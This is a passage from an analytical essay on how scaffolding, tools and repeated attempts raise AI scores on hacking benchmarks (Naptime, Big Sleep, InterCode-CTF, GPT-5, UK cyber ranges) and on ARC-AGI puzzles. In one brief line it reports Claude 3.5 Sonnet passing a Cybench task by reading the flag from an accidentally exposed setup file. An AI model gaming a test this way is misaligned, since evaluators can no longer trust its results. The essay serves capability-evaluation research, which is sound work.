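In the memory corruption tests, the model had to make the program crash. The trouble is that a program can damage its own memory and carry on as if nothing had happened, so a tester who waits for a crash will miss some successful inputs. Glazunov and Brand therefore added AddressSanitizer, a tool that builds checks into a program and stops it at the first forbidden memory access. They reran Meta's prompt with this detector before testing Naptime, which makes it possible to separate some of the effects. GPT-4 Turbo scored as follows:

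| Conditions | Original tasks | Tasks without the unintended crash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, original crash detection, 1 attempt | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Plain, AddressSanitizer, 1 attempt | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Plain, AddressSanitizer, 20 attempts | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On the original tasks, better detection doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32, although the model still had no tools and only one attempt. The change partly corrected a faulty grader, but AddressSanitizer also made some tasks easier. In the example that Glazunov and Brand published, the original program required the overflow to leave a particular value in memory. With AddressSanitizer, the program stopped as soon as the overflow began, and that counted as a success. Finding a flaw and controlling its effects are different skills, so the higher score does not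 prove that the original one underestimated GPT-4 Turbo's ability to control those effects.

Naptime's tools made little difference to scores when models had a single attempt. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.32 to 0.36, but Glazunov and Brand give no margins of error, so the rise could easily be chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell slightly, from 0.28 to 0.26.

The tools helped GPT-4 Turbo much more when it could also make repeated attempts. On the original tasks, its score rose by 0.04 with only the tools, by 0.10 with only the extra attempts, and by 0.44 with both, so the gain cannot be meaningfully divided between the two. Extra attempts probably helped less without the tools because repeated answers to the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If GPT-4 Turbo had had a 26% chance of solving each of the revised tasks on every attempt, 20 attempts without the tools would have solved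 practically all of them, but its score rose only to 0.32, which it had already reached after ten. In Naptime, separate attempts could follow different ideas and respond to what the program did, so trying again could help more.

The table's right-hand column corrects for a fault that made the original test too generous, though the test was too strict in other respects. Many of the generated programs contained a function that halted the program if it met an unexpected character. A model could trigger this with malformed input, without touching the intended flaw, and the test counted it as a crash. Glazunov and Brand removed the check and ran everything again. With 20 Naptime attempts, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.76 to 0.55 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.56 to 0.39, while Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly changed (0.60 to 0.58) and took a narrow lead. GPT-4 Turbo's plain score also fell, from 0.16 to 0.12.

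The headline for this category was a new top score of 0.76, up from 0.24. Hugging Face's *exploit tests*, the file of leaderboard scores, gives 0.236 to mistral-small-latest, a model from the French company Mistral, and 0.160 to GPT-4 Turbo, which also had 0.16 in Meta's results. Glazunov and Brand tried to run Mistral's models in Naptime but could not get the multi-step setup to work reliably, so they published no results for them. The rise from 0.24 to 0.76 is accurate as a comparison of top scores but misleading as a measure of how much Naptime helped a model, because it compares one plain attempt by Mistral's model with 20 attempts by GPT-4 Turbo, which had tools and a better crash detector, on tasks that included the unintended crash.

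On the corrected tasks, with the same crash detector and 20 attempts in both cases, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.32 to 0.55. This is a solid improvement, but much smaller than the one on buffer overflow. These models could probably do better still. On the original tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.68 when Glazunov and Brand doubled the attempts to 40, and they report 0.76 with 20 attempts of up to 32 steps instead of 16.

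### The argument over real software

Despite the models' scores, Glazunov and Brand thought that substantial progress was still needed before such tools could have a meaningful impact on Project Zero's daily work. Every benchmark program contains a flaw that the model can reach through the program's input, but in a large real system, much of the work is deciding where to look and what an attacker could influence. Glazunov and Brand compared solving the benchmark to the targeted fuzzing that an expert might do as part of a manual review.

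So in mid-2024, Glazunov and Brand were close to Meta's conclusion that models were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence, but they objected to the evidence for it. A test that prevents the model from working step by step gives low scores even to models that can find flaws, and they warned that testers could overlook a breakthrough that way. They re-examined only two of Meta's six categories, so their results don't cover, for example, the database attacks, on which most models had scored zero.

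Meta published a successor, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a month later. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that tools and scaffolding had improved results in Naptime and planned to explore them in future work. They again tested models on exploitation tasks without tools, and reported that Meta's new Llama 3 405B did 22% better than GPT-4 Turbo. Naptime had changed some scores by large multiples and reversed the order of two models, so a 22% lead in a test without tools is weak evidence about which model would be more useful to an attacker.

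Wan and colleagues also wrote that finding real vulnerabilities takes multi-step reasoning with feedback from analysis tools, and that current models could not do this. GPT-4 Turbo had just done something very similar in Naptime, though only on toy programs. Their narrower claim, that they saw no evidence of AI systems outperforming conventional tools and manual methods on software of realistic size, is better supported. Project Zero had not offered any such evidence as of July 2024.

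### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team told SQLite's developers in early October 2024, and they fixed it the same day, before it had appeared in an official release. Google Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used real software.

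The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.02 on the buffer overflow tasks after 20 plain attempts, although the exact version may have changed in between. That score gave little reason to expect that the model could find a flaw in SQLite.

The team had made the search easier in a realistic way. Attackers often look for variants of flaws that developers have already fixed, so the team gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code, with the developers' description of it, and asked for related problems that might remain. This gave the agent a definite place to start and removed part of the difficulty that Glazunov and Brand had described. The agent's first test failed because it relied on an extension missing from the setup. The agent found a substitute and, a few steps later, crashed the program through a slightly different flaw from the one it was looking for. It explained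 the cause clearly only after the crash.

The agent also seemed to have more information about SQLite than the researchers did, and it went straight to a useful feature. Such information could not help on Meta's benchmark, because its programs were randomly generated. Random generation protects a benchmark against memorised answers, but it also removes the benefit of general knowledge about well-known software, which a real attacker's model would have.

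It is unclear how impressive the discovery was compared with ordinary methods. Existing fuzzing setups for SQLite had missed the flaw, partly because one left out the relevant feature and another used an older version of the code. The team then failed to rediscover it in 150 CPU-hours with AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer, but AFL is not well suited to database queries. Google Project Zero described the results as highly experimental and thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective. One successful run also doesn't show how often the system would succeed.

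Google has made larger claims since then. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, reported that Big Sleep had used a lead from Google's threat analysts to find a second SQLite flaw, known only to attackers, and that Google had stopped the attackers from using it. Google refused to explain how, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, so outsiders can't judge how much the agent contributed and how much the analysts did. *Stronger with every update* (2026), from Google's Chrome security team, describes a newer agent, built around Gemini, that found a flaw that had been in the browser's code for more than 13 years.

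*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) provides a direct test of the 2024 caution about specialised fuzzers. It compares Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines, the browser components that run the code in web pages. Both tools routinely check new code in V8, Chrome's engine. From April to September 2026, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37.

Even here, the result depends on which reports are counted. Big Sleep filed 441 bug reports of all kinds and Fuzzilli filed 316, but Fuzzilli filed more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, 178 to 95. Many of those were duplicates or needed no action, and the final figures include only reports that led to a fix. Groß does not compare costs, because neither system had been tuned for cost.

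Big Sleep has therefore at least caught up with a strong specialised fuzzer on one well-tested target. Project Zero may still have been right in 2024, since the agent and its models have had two years to improve. The two tools find partly different flaws. Groß puts the overlap at 25% in the bug reports and at roughly 60% in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and recommends that software makers use both.

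## Later hacking evaluations: capture-the-flag tasks and GPT-5

Later in 2024, testers at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, got a similar result to Project Naptime's on a different benchmark. With simple prompts, ordinary tools and repeated attempts, they raised the number of hacking tasks GPT-4o solved from 26 to 79 out of 85. In August 2025, the security company XBOW reported far better results for GPT-5 than OpenAI had, but in that case nobody tested the same model on the same tasks in two different ways.

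### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, or CTF, the solver has to find a hidden string of text, called the flag, by breaking into a practice system or cracking a code. The flag might be in a file that the solver isn't supposed to read. People use CTFs for training and in competitions. They are also convenient for testing AI models, because a submitted flag is either right or wrong. Flags usually have a recognisable format, so when a model makes several attempts, the format is a fairly good way to tell which ones succeeded.

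*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 such tasks from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site. The model types commands on a virtual computer and reads the output.

Early scores were low. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in the benchmark creators' own test, and Google DeepMind reported in March 2024 that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81. In September 2024, a scaffold called EnIGMA, which gave the model special interactive tools, reached 72 of 100. Three months later, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported Palisade's best result, 81 of 85, or 95%.

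The percentages make Palisade's lead look bigger than it was. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks because twelve needed unavailable internet resources, two required the model to look at images, and one had an outdated answer. If all 15 counted as failures, Palisade's score would be 81%, against 72% for EnIGMA.

### How much newer models contributed

These results also came from different models. Fortunately, Turtayev and colleagues also ran three OpenAI models in the benchmark's original scaffold, on the same 85 tasks:

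| Conditions | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, 1 attempt | 40 | 26 | 49 |
| Original scaffold, 10 attempts | 53 | 43 | – |
| Palisade's scaffold, 5 attempts | – | 79 | – |

The original scaffold allowed ten actions per task and showed the model only its last five actions and at most 500 characters of each output. Models often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Palisade's scaffold kept the whole history, showed up to 3,500 characters of each output and allowed 30 turns. The testers also installed programs that models had tried to use. The model wrote down its reasoning before each action, a method called ReAct, and made a plan early in the attempt.

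GPT-4o solved 43 tasks with ten attempts in the old scaffold and 79 with five in the new one. The model and the tasks were the same, so the earlier scores were underestimates.

Newer models contributed much less. In the original scaffold, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved only nine more tasks than GPT-4. In the agent that solved a record 81 tasks, o1-preview wrote the plans and GPT-4o did everything else. When GPT-4o wrote the plans too, the total fell by two. When the smaller GPT-4o-mini did everything except the plans, the agent still solved 71.

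Turtayev and colleagues conclude that previous studies had missed part of what models could do. They showed this for GPT-4o, and to a lesser extent for GPT-4, which solved 13 more tasks with repeated attempts and no other change. The conclusion is plausible for Gemini 1.0 too, but they did not rerun that model.

GPT-4o's gain came from several changes to the setup. When the testers undid them one at a time, the agent solved two to four fewer tasks in most cases. The largest drop, eight tasks, came from restoring the original way of reading commands from the model's replies. These figures probably understate how much each change would have helped in the original scaffold, because in each test the agent still had five attempts and all the other improvements, which often let it make up for the missing one.

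Memorised answers are a more serious concern, because picoCTF's tasks are public. The agent occasionally submitted a flag that belonged to a different task. When the testers asked it to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks may have been very easy. Turtayev and colleagues think the training data included part of the benchmark, and that this may explain why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini. Memorisation can't explain most of GPT-4o's improvement, since the model could have recalled the same flags in the original scaffold. Even without those nine tasks, GPT-4o would have solved at least 70.

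### Missing programs and faulty tasks

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the AI lab Transluce, describes a tool that uses language models to search through trajectories, the records of a model's runs. The researchers applied it to runs on the same benchmark, InterCode-CTF, by a GPT-4o release slightly newer than the one Palisade used. That release had succeeded in 68.6% of its runs, with five runs on each of 79 tasks.

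Some of the failures came from the test setup rather than a lack of hacking skill. In one task the model had to download a file, but the scaffold had no internet access. In others it called programs that weren't installed. After the researchers turned on network access and installed the missing programs, GPT-4o's score rose to 78%.

That left 11 tasks that GPT-4o had failed in all five runs. Four of them were broken. One had a mistake in the answer key, and another asked for the owner of an internet address that had since changed hands. The other two required the model to look at images, which the scaffold did not allow.

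GPT-4o solved five of the remaining seven after the researchers gave it hints or corrected its code. These successes are weaker evidence of an underestimate, because the researchers sometimes did part of the task by helping. In one case, the model had found a hidden file but ignored it until the researchers pointed it out. A good hacker would have investigated the file without being told.

The tool also showed that one score was too high. On a copy of Cybench, a harder benchmark with professional-level CTFs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved one task by reading the flag in an accidentally exposed setup file. After the researchers removed the flag from that file, Claude failed the task ten times in a row.

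InterCode-CTF soon became too easy to be much use for evaluating the best models. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) uses it as the easiest of three levels of hacking challenges.

### GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. OpenAI found the reasoning version of GPT-5 comparable to its predecessor o3 on capture-the-flag tasks, though its scores were slightly lower. OpenAI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan an attack and carry out a series of steps. Like o3, GPT-5 could not solve any of them unaided, including the easy ones.

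OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 did not reach its threshold for high cyber risk. It added that the results were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

The low scores are probably not due to too few attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI runs each CTF task 16 times and reports pass@12, and it counts a cyber range as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Epoch also notes that OpenAI tested o3 in an older CTF setup and GPT-5 in a revised one, so the two models' scores may not be directly comparable.

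The security firm Irregular, which tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, was somewhat more positive. It found GPT-5 smarter than earlier models and better at planning and carrying out several steps, but not dependable as a hacking tool. The model sometimes identified the right approach but didn't pursue it.

### GPT-5 in XBOW's agent

XBOW sells an AI agent that looks for security flaws in its customers' websites and software. It has tools designed for language models, and a coordinator that assigns work to a team of specialised agents. On 15 August, de Moor and Ziegler reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (2025) that GPT-5 had raised the agent's pass rate on internal benchmarks to 79%. The previous best was 55%, with a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models.

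The agent also did better on real systems. In a single run with GPT-5, it found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the older version found, while the older version found 23% of those found with GPT-5. In a timed comparison on live targets, the GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many. The "doubling" in the title refers to this result, since 79% is only about 1.4 times 55%.

XBOW has an obvious interest in showing that its product brings out the best in a model, and outsiders can't check the internal tasks. But the main problem is that XBOW kept the scaffold and changed the model, the reverse of what Glazunov and Brand had done in Naptime. The rise from 55% to 79% therefore measures how much better GPT-5 was than the Claude and Gemini combination, not how much the agent added to GPT-5. XBOW could have measured the agent's contribution by running GPT-5 on the internal tasks without the agent,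 or by running the agent on OpenAI's tasks. De Moor and Ziegler report no figures for either, and they say explicitly that they don't dispute OpenAI's measurements.

XBOW's results conflict with OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-5 was level with o3. XBOW had gained little from o3, and the Claude and Gemini combination had worked best in its agent at the time, so o3 would presumably have scored below 55%, well behind GPT-5.

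De Moor and Ziegler suggest a reason. Early reasoning models tended to think at length before looking at the target, which is a poor way to search for an unknown flaw. GPT-5 was better at combining exploration with planning and could write long sequences of commands without mistakes. Those skills may matter less on OpenAI's CTFs than on a large, unfamiliar website, so the tests may have measured different abilities.

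Evidence from outside XBOW also suggests that GPT-5 was a capable hacker. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered it in three live competitions with newly written tasks, so it could not have memorised the answers. It came 25th of 368 teams in the hardest one, finishing between two of the world's top ten teams. The researchers used only ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, with a prompt of a few lines. But a person passed the tasks to the model and showed it the error messages when a solution failed. The researchers did not enter o3 for comparison, and they used the more powerful GPT-5 Pro for at least some of the tasks. They wrote that AI could not yet carry out complete cyber operations on its own, which agrees with OpenAI's results on the ranges.

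The conclusion that GPT-5 was no better at hacking than o3 turned out to be wrong, although nobody has shown that OpenAI's scores were too low for the conditions in which it tested GPT-5. OpenAI's warning about lower bounds should have discouraged that conclusion. The warning also weakens OpenAI's own finding that GPT-5 did not cross the risk threshold, since it might have done so with a better scaffold.

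XBOW's results don't show that GPT-5 crossed the threshold, either. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* describes later XBOW tests in which GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities and its successor, GPT-5.5, missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without access to a target's source code than GPT-5 did with it.

### Cyber capability in December 2026

The best models can now break into simulated company networks without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, is well defended, and its designers did not plant any way to break in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. As recently as April,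 the institute had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

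The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but an ordinary user could not expect the same results.

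GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than the Astra models' successes. When the AI Security Institute tested another model on earlier ranges, its scores were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit might help GPT-5.6 Sol as well. But GPT-5.6 Sol also did much worse than GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a separate set of tests that uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level.

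## The ARC puzzles: sampling thousands of programs from one model

In ARC Prize's standard test, GPT-4o solved 5% of a set of puzzles that most people find easy. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had the same model write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that worked on the puzzle's examples. A version of this method scored 43%. Repeated attempts had also helped in the hacking tests, but Greenblatt used far more of them. People disagree about whether the model or the search through its programs solved the puzzles.

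### What the puzzles look like

François Chollet introduced the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Testing it therefore requires tasks that nobody can prepare for, so every ARC puzzle follows a different rule. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, usually three, and has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

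Here is an invented puzzle, smaller and easier than most real ones, with a digit for each colour and 0 for black:

```
          Example 1    Example 2    Example 3    Test
Input     3 0 0        0 0 0        4 0 6        7 0 0
          0 0 0        5 5 0        0 4 0        7 2 0
          0 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 0

Output    0 0 3        0 0 0        6 0 4        ? ? ?
          0 0 0        0 5 5        0 4 0        ? ? ?
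          0 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 0        ? ? ?
```

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 7, 0 2 7 and 0 0 0. A quarter turn clockwise would also fit the first pair, and pushing the coloured cells against the right edge would also fit the first two. The third pair rules out both.

The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas about objects, shapes and counting that children pick up by about the age of four. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles.

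The benchmark has several sets of puzzles, which later caused some confusion. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page lists 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles, 100 private ones for the competition, and the 100 semi-private ones, which the foundation added in mid-2024. The training puzzles are clearly easier than the rest.

### Low scores for direct answers

ARC Prize gave every model the same bare prompt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these scores:

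| Model | Public evaluation puzzles | Semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| o1-mini | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

Older models had done even worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0 and GPT-4 close to 0, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In that article, Chollet explains the scores by describing a language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. A prompt retrieves one, and the model applies it. In his view, such a system can become skilled at anything its training data covers, but it can't put together a new program for a new kind of task. Making the models bigger had not helped much. Simple brute-force search, with no language model, had solved up to half of the puzzles years earlier.

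Chollet had put it more bluntly on a podcast in June 2024: "Even children can do them but LLMs cannot."

### Greenblatt's method

Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, found that part of the problem was GPT-4o's poor vision. The model could not read the colours in pictures of grids larger than 12 by 12, and did quite badly even at 8 by 8. Greenblatt therefore gave it each grid both as a picture and in several text versions. One version labelled every cell with its coordinates, and another listed the cells of each colour, grouped into connected shapes. If the input and output grids were the same size, the prompt could also list the cells that had changed.

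Greenblatt prompted GPT-4o to reason about the rule, then about how to program it, and then to write the program in Python. The prompt was usually about 30,000 tokens long and included several examples of such reasoning that he had written by hand. He used different examples for puzzles in which the grid changes size.

With four versions of this prompt, he collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle and ran them all on the example inputs. On most puzzles, few or none of the programs reproduced every example output. For these puzzles, he took the 12 programs that came closest, showed GPT-4o each one's output alongside the correct output, and asked for a corrected version. This added about 3,000 programs per puzzle.

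Finally, Greenblatt took the programs that got every example right, ran them on the test input, and submitted the three most common outputs. The project took him six days and cost about $40,000 in GPT-4o fees.

### The examples as a verifier

The method works because every ARC puzzle, unlike the weather task, includes a way to check candidate programs. Anyone can run a program on the three example inputs and compare the results with the example outputs. A program that implements the wrong rule will usually get at least one cell wrong, so Greenblatt could discard thousands of failures without knowing the answer. He also asked for programs for this reason, since there is nothing to check an answer grid for the test input against.

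A wrong program can pass this check. If the puzzle above had only its first two pairs, a program that pushes cells to the right would pass and then give the wrong answer. Voting reduces this risk because correct programs all produce the same output, while wrong ones can produce many different outputs.

Greenblatt's score is stricter than pass@k, because his system had to pick its three answers itself.

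### What each part contributed

Greenblatt reported scores for several stages of the method, all on the same 100 public evaluation puzzles:

| Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,024 from the first prompt | 25% |
| 1,024 from the best prompt | 30% |
| 2,048 from the best prompt | 34% |
| 5,120 from all four prompts | 37% |
| The same 5,120 plus about 3,000 revisions | 50% |

With the best prompt, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. The line fitted to this trend gives a score of about 10% at eight programs, the lowest number Greenblatt used in the fit. GPT-4o's direct answers had scored 9% on the full public set. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that asking for programs did little by itself and most of the gain came from having many to choose from.

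Revision surprised Greenblatt the most. It solved about a fifth of the 63% of puzzles that were still unsolved, raising the share solved from 37% to 50%.

With sampling alone, going from 34% to 50% at 3 points per doubling would have taken a little over five doublings, or about 80,000 programs. Greenblatt's own fit gives 100,000. By that fit, about 3,000 revisions replaced more than 90,000 new programs, probably because GPT-4o constantly made simple coding mistakes, such as being off by one cell. A revision can start from a program that is already mostly right, while a new attempt has to find the rule again and avoid every mistake.

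### How far the comparison holds

Greenblatt's 50% score has a standard error of about 5 points because it is based on only 100 puzzles. He allowed three guesses per puzzle, as the original rules did, while the competition had moved to two. This made little difference, since he scored 48% with two guesses. He also used more than 1,000 times as much computing power per puzzle as earlier entrants, who might have done better with the same resources.

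The title's claim of a record ("SoTA", short for state of the art) was a mistake. Greenblatt compared his 50% with a previous best of 34%, but the 34% came from the private puzzles, and the same earlier system had scored 52% on the public ones. After a commenter pointed this out, Greenblatt agreed that he would not have claimed a record if he had known.

Another commenter objected that the public puzzles were on GitHub and almost certainly in GPT-4o's training data. Greenblatt's method also scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles, which mostly answers the objection, because GPT-4o would hardly have done so well on unpublished puzzles if it had merely memorised the public ones. ARC Prize reports that he used 2,048 programs per puzzle to get that score, which remained the best on the foundation's public leaderboard until December.

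The fairest comparison is therefore between GPT-4o's two scores on the semi-private puzzles, 5% and 43%. The 5% was accurate for GPT-4o answering directly, but far too low as an estimate of what somebody could get it to do in a week.

### Who solved the puzzles?

Several readers thought the credit belonged to Greenblatt. One argued that a person, not GPT-4o, had come up with the strategy by studying the benchmark, devising a procedure for it and giving the model part of the work. Some details of the method support this. For example, Greenblatt's system rejected any answer identical to the test input because no ARC puzzle has such an answer, a fact the model did not discover.

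Greenblatt replied that nobody talks about people this way. Mechanical engineers need schooling and design software, but we still say they do the engineering. Most of his effort had gone into writing examples and making up for GPT-4o's poor vision.

His results partly support him. The first prompt showed grids as pictures and plain rows of digits, without the lists of shapes and changed cells. Adding those lists, separate prompts for the two kinds of puzzle, and some new examples raised the score at 1,024 programs only from 25% to 30%. The rest of the method is to write a program, test it, and fix it or try again, as a programmer would with any task that comes with worked examples. But even the first prompt contained handwritten solutions to ARC puzzles, and he didn't test the method without them.

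Chollet thought the result fit his own view. In remarks quoted under Greenblatt's post, he calls the method program synthesis, which means searching through possible programs and checking each one exactly. The number of possible programs grows explosively with their length, so the search needs a language model's intuition to guide it to the right region. In his account, the system as a whole solves the puzzle, with GPT-4o supplying the intuition.

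ARC Prize also objected to the inefficiency, arguing that people consider only a handful of possible rules and that a system that needs 100 guesses only looks intelligent. The foundation estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. Extrapolating Greenblatt's trend of 3 points per doubling gives a similar figure, about 270 million programs per puzzle to reach the 85% required for the competition's grand prize.

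Greenblatt's main argument concerns Chollet's claim that language models don't learn anything once their training is over. He lists three statements that can't all be true:

1. Solving half of these puzzles takes at least a little learning on the spot.
2. Choosing among some 6,000 programs does not count as that learning.
3. Language models never learn on the spot.

Greenblatt rejects the third. He argues for the second on the grounds that selection can only find a correct program if the model has produced one. If he had drawn 6,000 Python programs at random, practically none would have done anything sensible with a grid. For a correct program to turn up in a few thousand tries, GPT-4o must give it a probability of very roughly one in a few thousand, which is far higher than its share of all possible programs. Since each puzzle has its own rule, the model must get information about that rule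 from the examples in the prompt.

The first statement is easier to attack, since brute-force search has solved half of the puzzles without learning anything. Greenblatt acknowledges this problem but thinks it applies much less to his approach than to a search through a special language of grid operations. That seems right, because the designers of such a language have already done much of the work of narrowing down the possible programs. So the result is decent evidence that GPT-4o could pick up part of a new rule from three examples. As Greenblatt says, it was still very bad at this by human standards, which is why he needed thousands of programs.

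Greenblatt also thought ARC-AGI was a poor measure of progress towards AI that could transform the world, because this much elicitation could raise the score without making the model better at more important tasks.

### Berman's evolutionary search

Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, read Greenblatt's post and tried to direct the search better. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), he reported a score of 53.6% with at most 500 programs per puzzle. ARC Prize verified the score on the semi-private puzzles, and its *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave 14% for the same model without the search.

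Greenblatt had revised programs once, but Berman did so over several generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first writes a large batch of programs. If none solves every example, the system ranks them by how many example grids they get completely right, then by how many individual cells. It shows Claude each of the best programs with its mistakes, and Claude writes new versions, which the system ranks in the same way. After at most four generations, the system submits the answers of the two best programs.

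Ranking can discard useful ideas. Suppose 30 programs solve the first two examples, and one other program solves only the third. If the ten best become parents, the program that solved the third example is lost. Berman therefore also used "pooled" prompts, which show Claude several parents at once, including, for each example, at least one that solved it, if any did.

He tested the value of generations on 60 training puzzles, with 200 calls to the model in each condition. One batch of 200 new programs solved 42 puzzles, and four generations of 50 solved 45, a difference that could easily be chance. The first generation of 50 solved 26 puzzles. The later generations added 19, only slightly more than the 16 gained by sampling 200 new programs instead of 50. Revision may matter more on hard puzzles, since Greenblatt's revisions added 13 points on the evaluation puzzles but only 6 on the easier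 training ones.

Berman's gain from 14% to 53.6% is about as large as Greenblatt's, but the two scores may come from different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARC Prize had published the 14% by September 2024, Anthropic updated the model in October, and Berman writes that he found the latest version best. His higher score than Greenblatt's does not show that evolution is the better method, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also beaten Greenblatt's model, GPT-4o, when both answered directly.

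Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a second version from September 2025, which uses xAI's model Grok 4 to develop instructions in plain English instead of Python, because the rules in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, are often awkward to express in code. Other copies of Grok 4 carry out the instructions on the example grids. This check is less exact than running a program, since a copy can misapply a correct rule. With at most 40 sets of instructions per puzzle, the system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at a cost of $8.42 per puzzle. Grok 4 alone had scored about 68% for about $1, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The search therefore added about 12 points, compared with about 40 in Berman's first version, as Grok 4 already solved two thirds of the puzzles and had less room to improve.

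A similar search still helped a lot on ARC-AGI-2, where scores had more room to rise. Chollet and colleagues verified that software from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. They list such results in a separate leaderboard category for refinements built around a commercial model.

### o3 and the models of 2026

Two weeks after Berman's first result, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 overtook it without any outside search program. ARC Prize tested a preview version on the semi-private puzzles, where it scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize later estimated that the runs cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, respectively. Taking about 170 times as many samples thus raised the score by about 12 points, or less than 2 points per doubling.

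These scores don't show that anyone had underestimated GPT-4o, because o3 was a new model. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough, though not yet general intelligence, and argued that more computing power could not have got GPT-4 to the same results. He was probably right in practice, since Greenblatt had estimated that GPT-4o would need about 2 million programs per puzzle to reach even 70% on the public set. But the 43% that GPT-4o reached with a search looks much closer to o3's result than the 5% it scored alone. Chollet guessed that o3 also searches, through possible chains of reasoning, with another model judging which ones are promising. If so, OpenAI had built into its system something like what Greenblatt and Berman had added from outside.

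OpenAI released a different version of o3 to the public in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Because the versions differ, these lower scores don't mean that the preview's scores were wrong.

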